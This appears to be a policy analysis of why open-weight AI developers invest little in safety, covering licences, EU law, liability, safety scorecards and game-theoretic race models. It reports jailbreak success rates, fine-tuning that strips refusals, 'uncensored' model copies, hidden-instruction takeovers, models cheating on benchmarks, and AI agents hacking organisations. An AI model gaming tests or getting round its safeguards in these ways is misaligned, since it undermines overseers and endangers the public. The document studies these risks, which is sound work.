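Moonshot has moved away from a standard licence in two steps. For Kimi K2, it added one condition to the MIT licence, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). For K3, any company with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to the model as a cloud service, according to Interconnected's *Kimi’s Tightrope*. Nearly all the cloud platforms that resell models exceed that limit.

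The K3 condition gives Moonshot a say in how large companies host its model, which DeepSeek gave up with R1. Moonshot could use its agreements with those companies to require a filter, monitoring or prompt reports of misuse. The revenue limit suggests that Moonshot's aim was commercial, and a licence condition won't stop a criminal with a private copy. But most people who can't run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model themselves use it through a hosting company, so conditions on hosts could protect more people than they would for a small model.

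The change could also make Moonshot lose its exemption in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it requires separate commercial agreements for particular uses, and charging above a certain scale of use counts as monetising the model. On that reading, Moonshot must keep technical documentation on K3, including its test results, and appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model has no systemic risk. The K2 condition is less clear, because the guidelines allow a licence to require credit but not to impose restrictions that begin at a certain number of users.

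Moonshot's attempt to earn more from K3 may have given it stronger reporting duties than DeepSeek has for R1, but the guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how to read the Act. A developer can, however, forbid clearly dangerous uses in its licence and keep the exemption for open models, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups.

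### Downstream misuse in court

No widely reported judgment has held an open-weight developer liable for what a stranger did with downloaded weights. The best-known American cases concern hosted chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the Character.AI app heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the app's maker, and against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were liable.

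The component theory is the part most relevant to open weights, because a model inside someone else's app is a component in the ordinary sense. But Google had close business ties to Character.AI, while DeepSeek usually doesn't know who has built what on R1. Liability for deliberate misuse would be harder still to establish, because a court would have to accept that the developer should have foreseen the crime and could reasonably have prevented it.

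Prosecutors have so far found it easier to pursue operators than model developers. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the people behind 16 websites that made fake nude images, but not the developers of the open image models that such sites commonly use. The case against an operator is much simpler because the operator chooses the harmful use, advertises it and charges for it.

A victim would also have to show that the weights made a difference. A developer could use OpenAI's marginal-risk argument as a legal defence, which becomes stronger with every comparable model released. Courts don't always accept this defence, because two people who each supply the means to cause harm may both be responsible.

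The threat of lawsuits could encourage safety training but discourage safety reporting. Fear of a negligence claim gives a developer a reason to train its model well, since ignoring a known and cheap precaution looks bad in court. But a published result such as R1's 85.9% unsafe answers under jailbreaks would help a claimant prove that the developer knew about the danger, so a lawyer might prefer a vague sentence to a table. There is no evidence that such advice explains Microsoft's "minor regression" or Alibaba's silence. Not testing at all also carries legal risk, because a court may ask why the developer never looked.

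The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers an injury or certain kinds of property damage from a defective product won't have to prove negligence, and a licence can't take away that right. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which clearly protects a volunteer who publishes code. Courts will have to decide whether the exemption also protects Alibaba or DeepSeek, which give weights away while selling access to the same models. The directive won't cover the release of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which came out on 4 December, five days before the cutoff.

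## Do reputation and customers reward safety work?

Laws require little safety work from most open-weight developers, but a developer known for unsafe models could still lose customers. DeepSeek's R1 is a useful case because it failed a well-publicised safety test soon after launch and people could choose other models.

### Cisco's test and R1's downloads

In early 2025 the networking company Cisco tested R1 with a program that searches automatically for jailbreaks. Its researchers drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench. The program found a working jailbreak for every request, a 100% attack success rate. People helped check the results, and the test cost less than $50. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's o1 had the lowest rate, at 26%, and the other models ranged from 36% to 96%.

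DeepSeek later got similar results in its own jailbreak tests, so R1's weakness was real. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have damaged R1's safety, but Cisco's test didn't compare training methods. Cisco also advised businesses to buy separate guardrails, which it sells.

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large open-weight model, was the one that scored 96%, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. It gave in to 48 of 50 requests, two fewer than R1. With a sample this small, a model that gave in 94% of the time would still score 100% in about one test out of 20. A company choosing between the two models therefore had almost no safety reason to prefer Llama, despite the headlines about R1.

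R1 still became the most downloaded open-weight model on Hugging Face by September 2025, so bad publicity evidently didn't stop people from trying it. But downloads are a poor measure of customers, because one company can download the same file many times as it starts new servers. Nobody counted the companies that decided against R1 after reading about Cisco's test, and the model might have been even more popular with a better safety record. Some people may also have wanted a model that rarely refuses, which several readers who commented on Cisco's post called an advantage.

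The publicity didn't lead DeepSeek to fix the problem either. More than a year later, Struppek and colleagues could still easily jailbreak V4-Pro. The model did refuse their plainly worded requests, so DeepSeek may have partly responded to criticism.

### Business customers and cloud hosts

A bank that puts a model in front of its customers has more to lose from a harmful answer than a hobbyist does. Direct evidence of what such buyers will pay for is scarce, but what developers publish provides some indirect evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 AI companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. The four that sell mainly to businesses had an average score more than twice that of the seven that also run consumer apps. The researchers suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on the model's risks, and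 so wants to know more about it.

IBM fits this explanation best. It advertises its Granite models as trustworthy enough for businesses, and it scored 95 for its open-weight model Granite 3.3, the highest in the index's history. It was also the only company to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could fully reproduce. Releasing weights therefore doesn't prevent a developer from reporting in detail.

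But business customers don't always have this effect. Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored 39, below Google and Anthropic. One company that declined to take part told the researchers that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for companies focused on business customers. And despite IBM's reporting, Granite had fewer downloads than R1.

Cloud hosts may weaken the pressure on developers to make their models safe, because hosts can add the protection that a model lacks. Microsoft offered R1 on its Azure cloud within days of the model's January 2025 launch, with a content filter on by default. In April it published its own retrained version, MAI-DS-R1, meant to be safer and to answer questions that R1 avoided for political reasons. Because R1's weights are open, Microsoft could change behaviour it found unsatisfactory, whereas a customer of a closed model has to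 persuade the developer or leave.

### Why governments restricted DeepSeek

Several governments acted against DeepSeek in 2025, mostly because of where its data went.

| Authority | Action in 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, January | Privacy |
| Taiwan | Barred government agencies from using DeepSeek, from late January | Information security |
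| Australia | Banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, February | National security |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | Suspended new downloads of the app, February to April | Privacy |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner | Asked Apple and Google to remove the app, June | Data transfers to China |

Better refusals would not have prevented any of these actions. The privacy complaints concerned DeepSeek's app and don't apply to people who run R1 on their own computers, because no data reaches DeepSeek. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees weren't allowed to use the app because of data storage in China and possible propaganda. But Microsoft continued to offer the R1 model to its cloud customers.

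DeepSeek revised its privacy policy in response to South Korea, and its app returned to the country's app stores in April. This suggests the company will change its behaviour when it loses access to a market over a specific complaint. No government made a similar demand about jailbreaks, although CAISI publicised DeepSeek's weakness to them through tests later in the year.

Governments are also large customers and could set safety conditions when they buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order made purchases depend on how a model behaves, but it set no standard for resisting jailbreaks.

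### Investors and staff

DeepSeek had little need to reassure outside investors in 2025 because the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer owned and funded it. Alibaba has shareholders around the world, yet it scored lower than DeepSeek in Wan and colleagues' index. Any pressure from investors on Alibaba to disclose more had little effect.

Staff can put pressure on a developer by leaving, especially if a rival takes safety more seriously. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety, and joined Anthropic. DeepSeek benefits instead from a reputation for openness. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that publishing research and releasing models openly helps attract talented people. Researchers who join for that reason will probably care more about whether DeepSeek releases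 strong models than about how often those models refuse requests.

### Two public scorecards

Published scores could help customers and staff if they can't easily judge safety work themselves. Wan and colleagues' index gives a company one point for each of 100 specific disclosures it makes. Two researchers score every item separately, and the company can then correct mistakes or add information. The companies' responses raised their scores by nearly ten points on average.

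The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It gave the evidence to seven outside experts, who graded each company from F (0) to A+ (4.3) in six areas. The experts decided how to weight the 37 indicators within those areas. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

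The table shows the five developers' results. The "risk items" are the ten disclosures in Wan and colleagues' index that cover the model's risks and the measures taken against them.

| Developer | Transparency score, December 2025 | Risk items disclosed, of 10 | Safety grade, July 2026 | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35 (for o3) | 7 | C (2.28) | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 (for R1) | 2 | F (0.47) | D− |
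| Alibaba | 26 (for Qwen3) | 0 | D− (0.87) | C− |
| Microsoft | Declined to take part | – | Not covered | – |
| Moonshot | Not covered | – | Not covered | – |

OpenAI and DeepSeek scored only three points apart on transparency, but they disclosed different things. DeepSeek earned points for describing R1's design and the computers that trained it, while OpenAI earned most of the points for risks. One of the risk items requires a developer to test a model before release and publish the results with it. DeepSeek published its safety tests in *Nature* eight months after releasing R1, too late to count. OpenAI's score is for o3, a closed model, so it doesn't measure how well the company documented gpt-oss.

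The scores fit the idea that OpenAI reports on safety to protect its closed products and its public commitments. A general preference for openness can't explain its safety reporting, because it disclosed at most 3 of the 34 items about data, computing and other resources used to build o3. DeepSeek and Alibaba are known mainly for their open models and had published no safety framework by June 2026. But a valuable reputation doesn't always lead to more reporting. Microsoft has one too, and it declined to take part in the transparency index.

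### Did low scores change anything?

The Future of Life Institute (2026) says the aim of the safety index is "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The record so far suggests that this pressure works mainly on companies that already want a good score.

The transparency index had its clearest success in its second edition. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, largely because companies published new information for it. Companies scored in both years each disclosed something new on about 17 items. In the 2025 edition, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and some participants revealed for the first time how they protect their model weights from theft.

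Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 30% of the companies its researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The average score fell to 41. That drop overstates the decline in transparency, because the new index was harder and kept only nine of the old items unchanged. But some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI, whose score fell from 49 to 35, no longer disclosed which company supplied its computing, though it had named Microsoft a year earlier.

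Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. DeepSeek seems to care at least slightly, because it replied when the researchers sent it their initial scores, although it hadn't prepared a report of its own.

The safety index has had even less visible effect on the Chinese developers. DeepSeek got an F, with a score of 0.37, in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It got a D that December and another F in July 2026. Alibaba got a D− in the last two editions. Neither company answered the institute's questionnaire in 2026, and the institute listed no progress worth highlighting at DeepSeek. Small changes between editions mean little because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer in 2026.

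Meta more plausibly responded, because it rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But Meta and several others updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached, so the law could explain the improvement equally well.

Good scores didn't keep companies to their promises either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the top four, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. For these companies, the fear of falling behind seems to have outweighed any damage from breaking a promise. Max Tegmark, president of the institute that publishes the grades, blamed poor results in the previous edition on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune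 (2025), which suggests that he doesn't expect grades to be enough.

### Do scorecards measure paperwork?

A developer with a poor grade can reply that scorecards measure documents, and that its models may be safer than those documents suggest. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The Future of Life Institute concedes that poor practice is hard to tell from poor disclosure because companies control what they publish.

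The way the institute calculates its scores supports this objection. Only one of the six areas, current harms, looks mainly at how models behave, and even that includes user privacy and military contracts. Suppose a developer earned an A (4.0) for current harms but an F in everything else because it published nothing and had no formal policies. Its overall score would be

$$\frac{4.0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0}{6} \approx 0.67$$

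which is lower than Alibaba's 0.87.

Alibaba's C− for current harms is one step below OpenAI's C and well above DeepSeek's D−. This agrees with outside tests that found Alibaba's Qwen models harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's. The institute describes Alibaba's benchmark results as stronger than expected. But a customer who looked only at the overall grades would think Alibaba much closer to DeepSeek than to OpenAI.

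Documents still matter for dangers that customers can't easily check, such as help with biological weapons. Buyers can therefore learn something useful from the F that Alibaba and DeepSeek both received for risk assessment, even if the companies' models refuse harmful requests well.

Scorecards that test how models behave avoid much of the paperwork problem. In December 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that scores models on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, while open-weight models from Moonshot, Z.ai and Nvidia were among the worst. Instructions hidden in the material a model was reading took control of an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time and of Google's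 closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time.

These results also show that a company's overall grade is a poor guide to a particular model. Google DeepMind came third in the 2026 safety index, and Gemini 4 Argon resisted hidden instructions better than any other model, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases.

Behavioural scores depend heavily on the choice of test. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report on closed models, Conley and Chang (2026) found that the models ranked differently under single-prompt attacks than under attacks spread over a conversation. They warn against basing safety decisions on the single-prompt figure alone.

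Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". He points out that companies hosting an open model themselves want to know how it behaves by default. Those companies can compare two models' scores on hidden instructions when choosing between them, so a poor score is more likely to lose a developer business than a poor governance grade.

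## Is light safety investment a stable equilibrium for open-weight developers?

Light safety investment is a stable equilibrium if no developer would gain by changing its own level of investment alone. Such an equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, including the developers. A developer that does more than its rivals loses out, so appeals to individual companies won't achieve much. Light investment seems to be an equilibrium for frontier-risk evaluations and, less clearly, for training against jailbreaks. It isn't one for running hosted filters or training models to refuse undisguised harmful requests, which most of these developers already do.

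### Races in theory

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, e. At e = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

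A team that cuts its safety slightly has a better chance of winning, which is worth more to it when enmity is high. But it also runs a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at

$$\text{safety} = \frac{\mu}{e \times n}$$

where n is the number of teams. (If the fraction is above 1, teams choose full safety.) With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Two teams with half the enmity choose full safety.

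In the model, the chance of disaster is 67% instead of 50% when two teams know both their own and each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Open-weight developers publish benchmark scores with every release, so they know a good deal about each other. The model fits them poorly in other ways. It has a single race with a single prize, while Moonshot and DeepSeek release new models every few months. It also assumes that the winner suffers from a disaster it causes, whereas a company that releases weights may never find out that a stranger used them in an attack.

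In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) treat light safety investment as a collective action problem. Every company would prefer that all of them took more care, but each gains by taking less. Cooperation is easier if the companies trust each other, gain a lot when everyone cooperates, and lose a lot when nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating alone. These last two conditions are fairly favorable for open-weight developers, since safety training probably lowers a competent developer's benchmark scores by only a few points. Trust is harder, because developers can't check their rivals' unpublished tests.

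Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. They add that the advantage of being first may be small or absent in AI, because a follower can use the leader's research for free. This applies strongly to open models. DeepSeek, for instance, built its smaller versions of R1 on Qwen and Llama.

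In later models, developers can react to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, firms that care only about profit hold back without any government telling them to. In between, both outcomes are possible.

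Suppose, for illustration, that profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both keep pace with safety research. Both firms then do better by holding back together only if racing carries an effective disaster risk above 10% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, but in their model teams choose only once, so they can't punish cheating.

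*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar middle region, where mutual safety and mutual unsafety are both stable. Two developers that both play safe earn 59 points each. One that plays unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6, unless a private disaster wipes out its earnings. Mutual safety is therefore stable only if the probability of disaster is at least 1 − 59/121.6, or about 51%. Mutual unsafety remains stable up to about 92%.

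More competitors probably make restraint harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work showing that a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed. Armstrong and colleagues found much the same in most cases. But in all these models a developer holds back only to avoid harm to itself, and an open-weight developer bears little of the harm that other people do with its weights.

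### A model of two developers

A simpler model can include this directly. Each of two developers chooses heavy or light safety investment. Heavy investment pays when

$$r + s \times H \times (1-q) > c + d$$

On the right, c is the cost of the work and d is the market the developer loses through delay, lower scores or unwanted refusals. On the left, r is the gain in reputation, H is the harm the safeguards would prevent if everyone left them in place, and q is the share of misuse by people who remove them. The developer bears only a share s of any harm, through fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

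Nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer, so the numbers here are invented. Let c = 1, d = 3, H = 10 and q = 0.5. Suppose r is 2 when the rival invests lightly and 4 when it invests heavily, because customers who have seen careful work notice when another developer hasn't done it.

| Share of harm borne (s) | Rival's choice | Gain from heavy investment | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
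| 0.1 | Light | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 4 | Light |
| 0.1 | Heavy | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 4 | Heavy |
| 0.5 | Light | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | 4 | Heavy |
| 0.5 | Heavy | 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 | 4 | Heavy |

When developers bear a tenth of the harm, each does best by matching the other's level of safety investment. This gives two equilibria, one where both invest lightly and one where both invest heavily. If both invest lightly, neither gains by switching to heavy investment on its own. When they bear half the harm, each does better by investing heavily, whatever the other does.

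The assumption about reputation could also be wrong, because a careful developer may stand out most when the rest of the industry is careless. If s is again 0.1, and r is 4 against a rival that invests lightly and 2 against one that invests heavily, each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival. One then invests heavily and the other lightly, so a mixed industry like the present one could also be an equilibrium.

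Making developers bear more of the harm encourages heavy safety investment more than making safeguards harder to remove does. If a developer bears 10% of the harm (s = 0.1), even safeguards that nobody could remove would raise its gain from investing heavily against a light rival only to 3, below the 4 needed to justify the investment. With q at 0.5, a developer would invest heavily against a light rival once it bore more than 40% of the harm.

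Light investment can also be both stable and wasteful. In the example, the safeguards prevent harm worth 5 and cost 1 to make. The developer loses another 3 in business, but that business goes to a rival and isn't lost to society.

### How long safeguards last once the weights are public

Fine-tuning can undo refusals much as earlier training created them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. They conclude that a small number of harmful examples is enough to remove refusals. They add that harmless training data can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts an open model for customer service may make it less safe without noticing.

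Refusals are probably easy to remove for the same reason that they are easy to train. Xie and colleagues could bring out refusals in a model with ten examples, which suggests that such training changes how a model responds to requests but not what it knows. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, support this. Researchers altered the weights so that the model refused less, and it could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. OpenAI got the same result when it retrained gpt-oss.

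Not every attacker needs the skill to do this. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. So q depends mostly on how many people would look for such a copy and could run it. q is probably lower for the largest models, which need expensive hardware.

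Methods that try to make safeguards survive fine-tuning haven't worked well so far. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best techniques for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge and resist relearning it withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues report that some of these techniques hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading ones.

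Removing dangerous material before training lasts longer than adding safeguards afterward. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times as resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning as methods applied after training did. An attacker has to use data and expertise to teach the model the missing ability, rather than reactivate it. Tse and colleagues add that filtering didn't lower performance on unrelated tasks in the studies they reviewed.

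Filtering training data has limits, though. An attacker can supply the missing information while using the model, for example by connecting it to a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know which texts produce which abilities, so developers have to guess what to remove.

Partial safety measures may achieve very little. OpenAI halved the biology data for gpt-oss, but this made little difference, perhaps because a model trained on a fact half as often still learns it. Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology because finding security holes draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. This may be why K3.1 Pro remained good at cybersecurity after Moonshot removed the relevant data.

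*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that withholding weights blocks only one way to remove a model's safeguards. Researchers also removed them from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's paid fine-tuning service. This is a good reason not to assume closed models are safe, but their developers can inspect the training data customers send and cancel accounts. A developer can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights.

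### How one light release lowers the bar for the next

How much harm a developer's safeguards prevent also depends on what its rivals have released. An attacker refused by one model may switch to another. This is the idea behind marginal risk, which several companies have written into their safety rules.

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the frameworks, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, refer to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. It must first confirm the facts and judge that the reduction won't meaningfully raise total risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing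 tools, including open-weight models.

This reasoning can overturn the best result in the two-developer model, where developers bear half the harm and heavy investment is always the better choice. Suppose a rival's light release already gives attackers most of what they want, so a developer's own safeguards would prevent harm of only 2 instead of 10. The gain from heavy investment falls from 4.5 to 2.5, which makes light investment the better choice again, and the next developer then faces two rivals that have invested lightly.

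Now that OpenAI has used this reasoning for gpt-oss, later developers can also compare their models with gpt-oss. OpenAI didn't need the clause about reducing safeguards, because it had judged gpt-oss below its High threshold.

Williams and colleagues argue that, for misuse, this reasoning holds only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. The reasoning is even weaker for accidents, such as bad medical advice, because each additional poorly safeguarded model reaches more people.

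A developer also has to judge a rival's abilities and safeguards correctly, which is difficult when the rival publishes little. If the weights are open, it can at least run the rival's model itself, as OpenAI did. But if it underestimates the rival's safeguards, it may lower its own unnecessarily.

Marginal risk can also look smallest when total risk is greatest. In the forum discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, one participant argued that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another participant disagreed, and arithmetic supports the objection. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 99.2%, compared with 96% if there were only two. Each developer can then truthfully claim to add only about 3 percentage points.

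One remedy is to compare every model with the same fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and only the second changes when a rival releases a model. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar choice. Companies hadn't agreed on a baseline by April 2026, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

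A developer that adopts a fixed safety baseline alone may hold back a model and lose customers while preventing hardly any harm, because attackers use another developer's model instead. The baseline works much better if most leading developers adopt it together.

### How well the model fits the five developers

Hosted filters, reporting and safety training involve such different costs and benefits that the model gives a different answer for each.

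A hosted filter is cheap, and users can't remove it from the developer's own service. Chinese law also makes a developer responsible for what its service produces, which raises s. Heavy investment should therefore be the better choice whatever rivals do. This prediction fits four of the five developers. The possible exception is Alibaba, whose report on Qwen3 describes no filter.

But DeepSeek's filter evidently didn't cover everything. Struppek and colleagues attacked V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service, where the old public jailbreak took about 15 minutes and worked every time. DeepSeek may face a high legal risk from political content in its Chinese app and a low one from a foreign customer's question about weapons. If so, it bears a smaller share of the harm from weapons answers and has less reason to filter them.

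A safety report prevents little harm by itself, so a developer's decision to publish one depends mostly on reputation, and publishing bad results can do that reputation more harm than good. The reputational gain probably also depends on what rivals publish, because a missing safety table looks odd only when others have one. If so, there could be one equilibrium in which developers publish safety results and another in which they don't. OpenAI already published such results for its closed models and continued with gpt-oss. DeepSeek published its results once it faced peer review at *Nature*.

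Two developers don't fit this account of reporting. Moonshot published safety results when its Chinese rivals hadn't, and Alibaba published none for a model that did well. Perhaps so few customers read safety results that publishing them barely improves a developer's reputation, in which case habit may matter more than incentives.

Training a model to refuse plain requests costs so little that even a small gain in reputation justifies it. This fits the outside tests, in which recent Chinese models refused most openly harmful requests. Developers have the least incentive to run frontier-risk evaluations, because these are slow and mainly protect people who aren't their customers. Only OpenAI's main report includes them.

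The model does not easily explain investment in jailbreak training, which costs more than training plain refusals and less than frontier-risk evaluation. Alibaba and DeepSeek work under the same Chinese rules and compete for many of the same users. If each did best by copying the other, their models should resist jailbreaks about equally well, but Qwen models resist them much better. Alibaba may gain more from a good reputation because it sells cloud computing to businesses. That is a guess, however, and since nobody has measured this gain, r, one could choose a value afterwards to explain almost any behaviour. A fairer test is whether developers changed their safety investment when their circumstances changed.

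### What has moved developers so far

DeepSeek is the best evidence that light safety investment is stable. R1 stayed popular despite its publicised jailbreak failures, and V4-Pro still had the same weakness more than a year later. Neither customers nor regulators had penalised DeepSeek much for it, so the company had little reason to change.

Heavy investment hasn't been very stable either. The leading closed developers have retreated from their promises to pause. In the version of the model with two equilibria, developers would do the same once they began to doubt their rivals.

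Enforcement would be the most direct way out of an equilibrium of light safety investment because it would make the developer bear a larger share of the harm. The European Commission can now impose fines, but it hasn't announced one over an open-weight release. DeepSeek's concession to South Korea's privacy regulator gives some reason to expect that enforcement would work, though no authority has yet made a similar demand about jailbreaks.

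A serious incident could change opinion faster than a law could. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organisations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. The heads of other American companies supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to slow development. But these calls concern speed, and a company can slow down without training its models more carefully.

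The agents also ran on closed models, whose developers could investigate what had happened. Tse and colleagues stress that developers can't observe or trace what people do with downloaded weights, so an attack that uses an open model may never be linked to the model's developer. If nobody can identify the model, its developer loses neither money nor reputation, and even a terrible incident might barely change that developer's incentives. Victims and governments might instead blame open models in general, which would punish careful and careless developers alike.

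Government testing may already have had some effect. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, with its restriction on cybersecurity data, three months after UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3. The timing suggests a response, but Moonshot also had its own test results and could have made the same decision without the government assessment. DeepSeek had also received bad results from CAISI, and its case shows that testing alone isn't enough to change a developer's practices.

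Developers could also stop releasing open weights, either entirely or only for their strongest models, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. A closed release makes safeguards much harder to remove and gives the developer sole control of the service, so both q and s change in ways that favor heavier investment. But companies also have commercial reasons to close their models, and a developer that stays open can attract the users who want weights. One company's exit therefore doesn't end light investment among the rest.

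Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better than planned at finding security holes and needed hardening first. Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners tested it before wider access. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. Its licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a Z.ai security review, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026).

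Z.ai accepted a two-week delay and publicly reported GLM-5.3's cyber abilities. By its own figures, the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The company had published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, so this was a change of practice, and the market evidently didn't prevent it.

The delay did less to make the weights themselves safer. Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but apparently not to make its safeguards durable. By 1 October, Anthropic had reported that relatively simple techniques could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards, even without altering the model. In its tests, GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in making open ones look dangerous, but its finding about the safeguards agrees with most other evidence on how long refusals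 last.

A shared norm could lead several developers to invest more in safety together, even if none would do so alone. Safety frameworks spread quickly in 2025. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than half of them published that year, and notes that many of the measures are voluntary. Williams and colleagues' list doesn't include Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. It does include Microsoft, which published its framework two months before Phi-4-reasoning but reported no frontier-risk evaluation in that model's safety section.

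The framework by Tse and colleagues is the most relevant candidate for such a norm, because a Chinese open-weight developer helped write it. They call for testing models after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and for stricter danger thresholds than closed models need. They sort releases into green, yellow and red zones. A green model can be released in full, a yellow one needs a staged or restricted release, and a red one is withheld until it is evaluated again. They also want developers to review periodically whether small increases in risk have added up.

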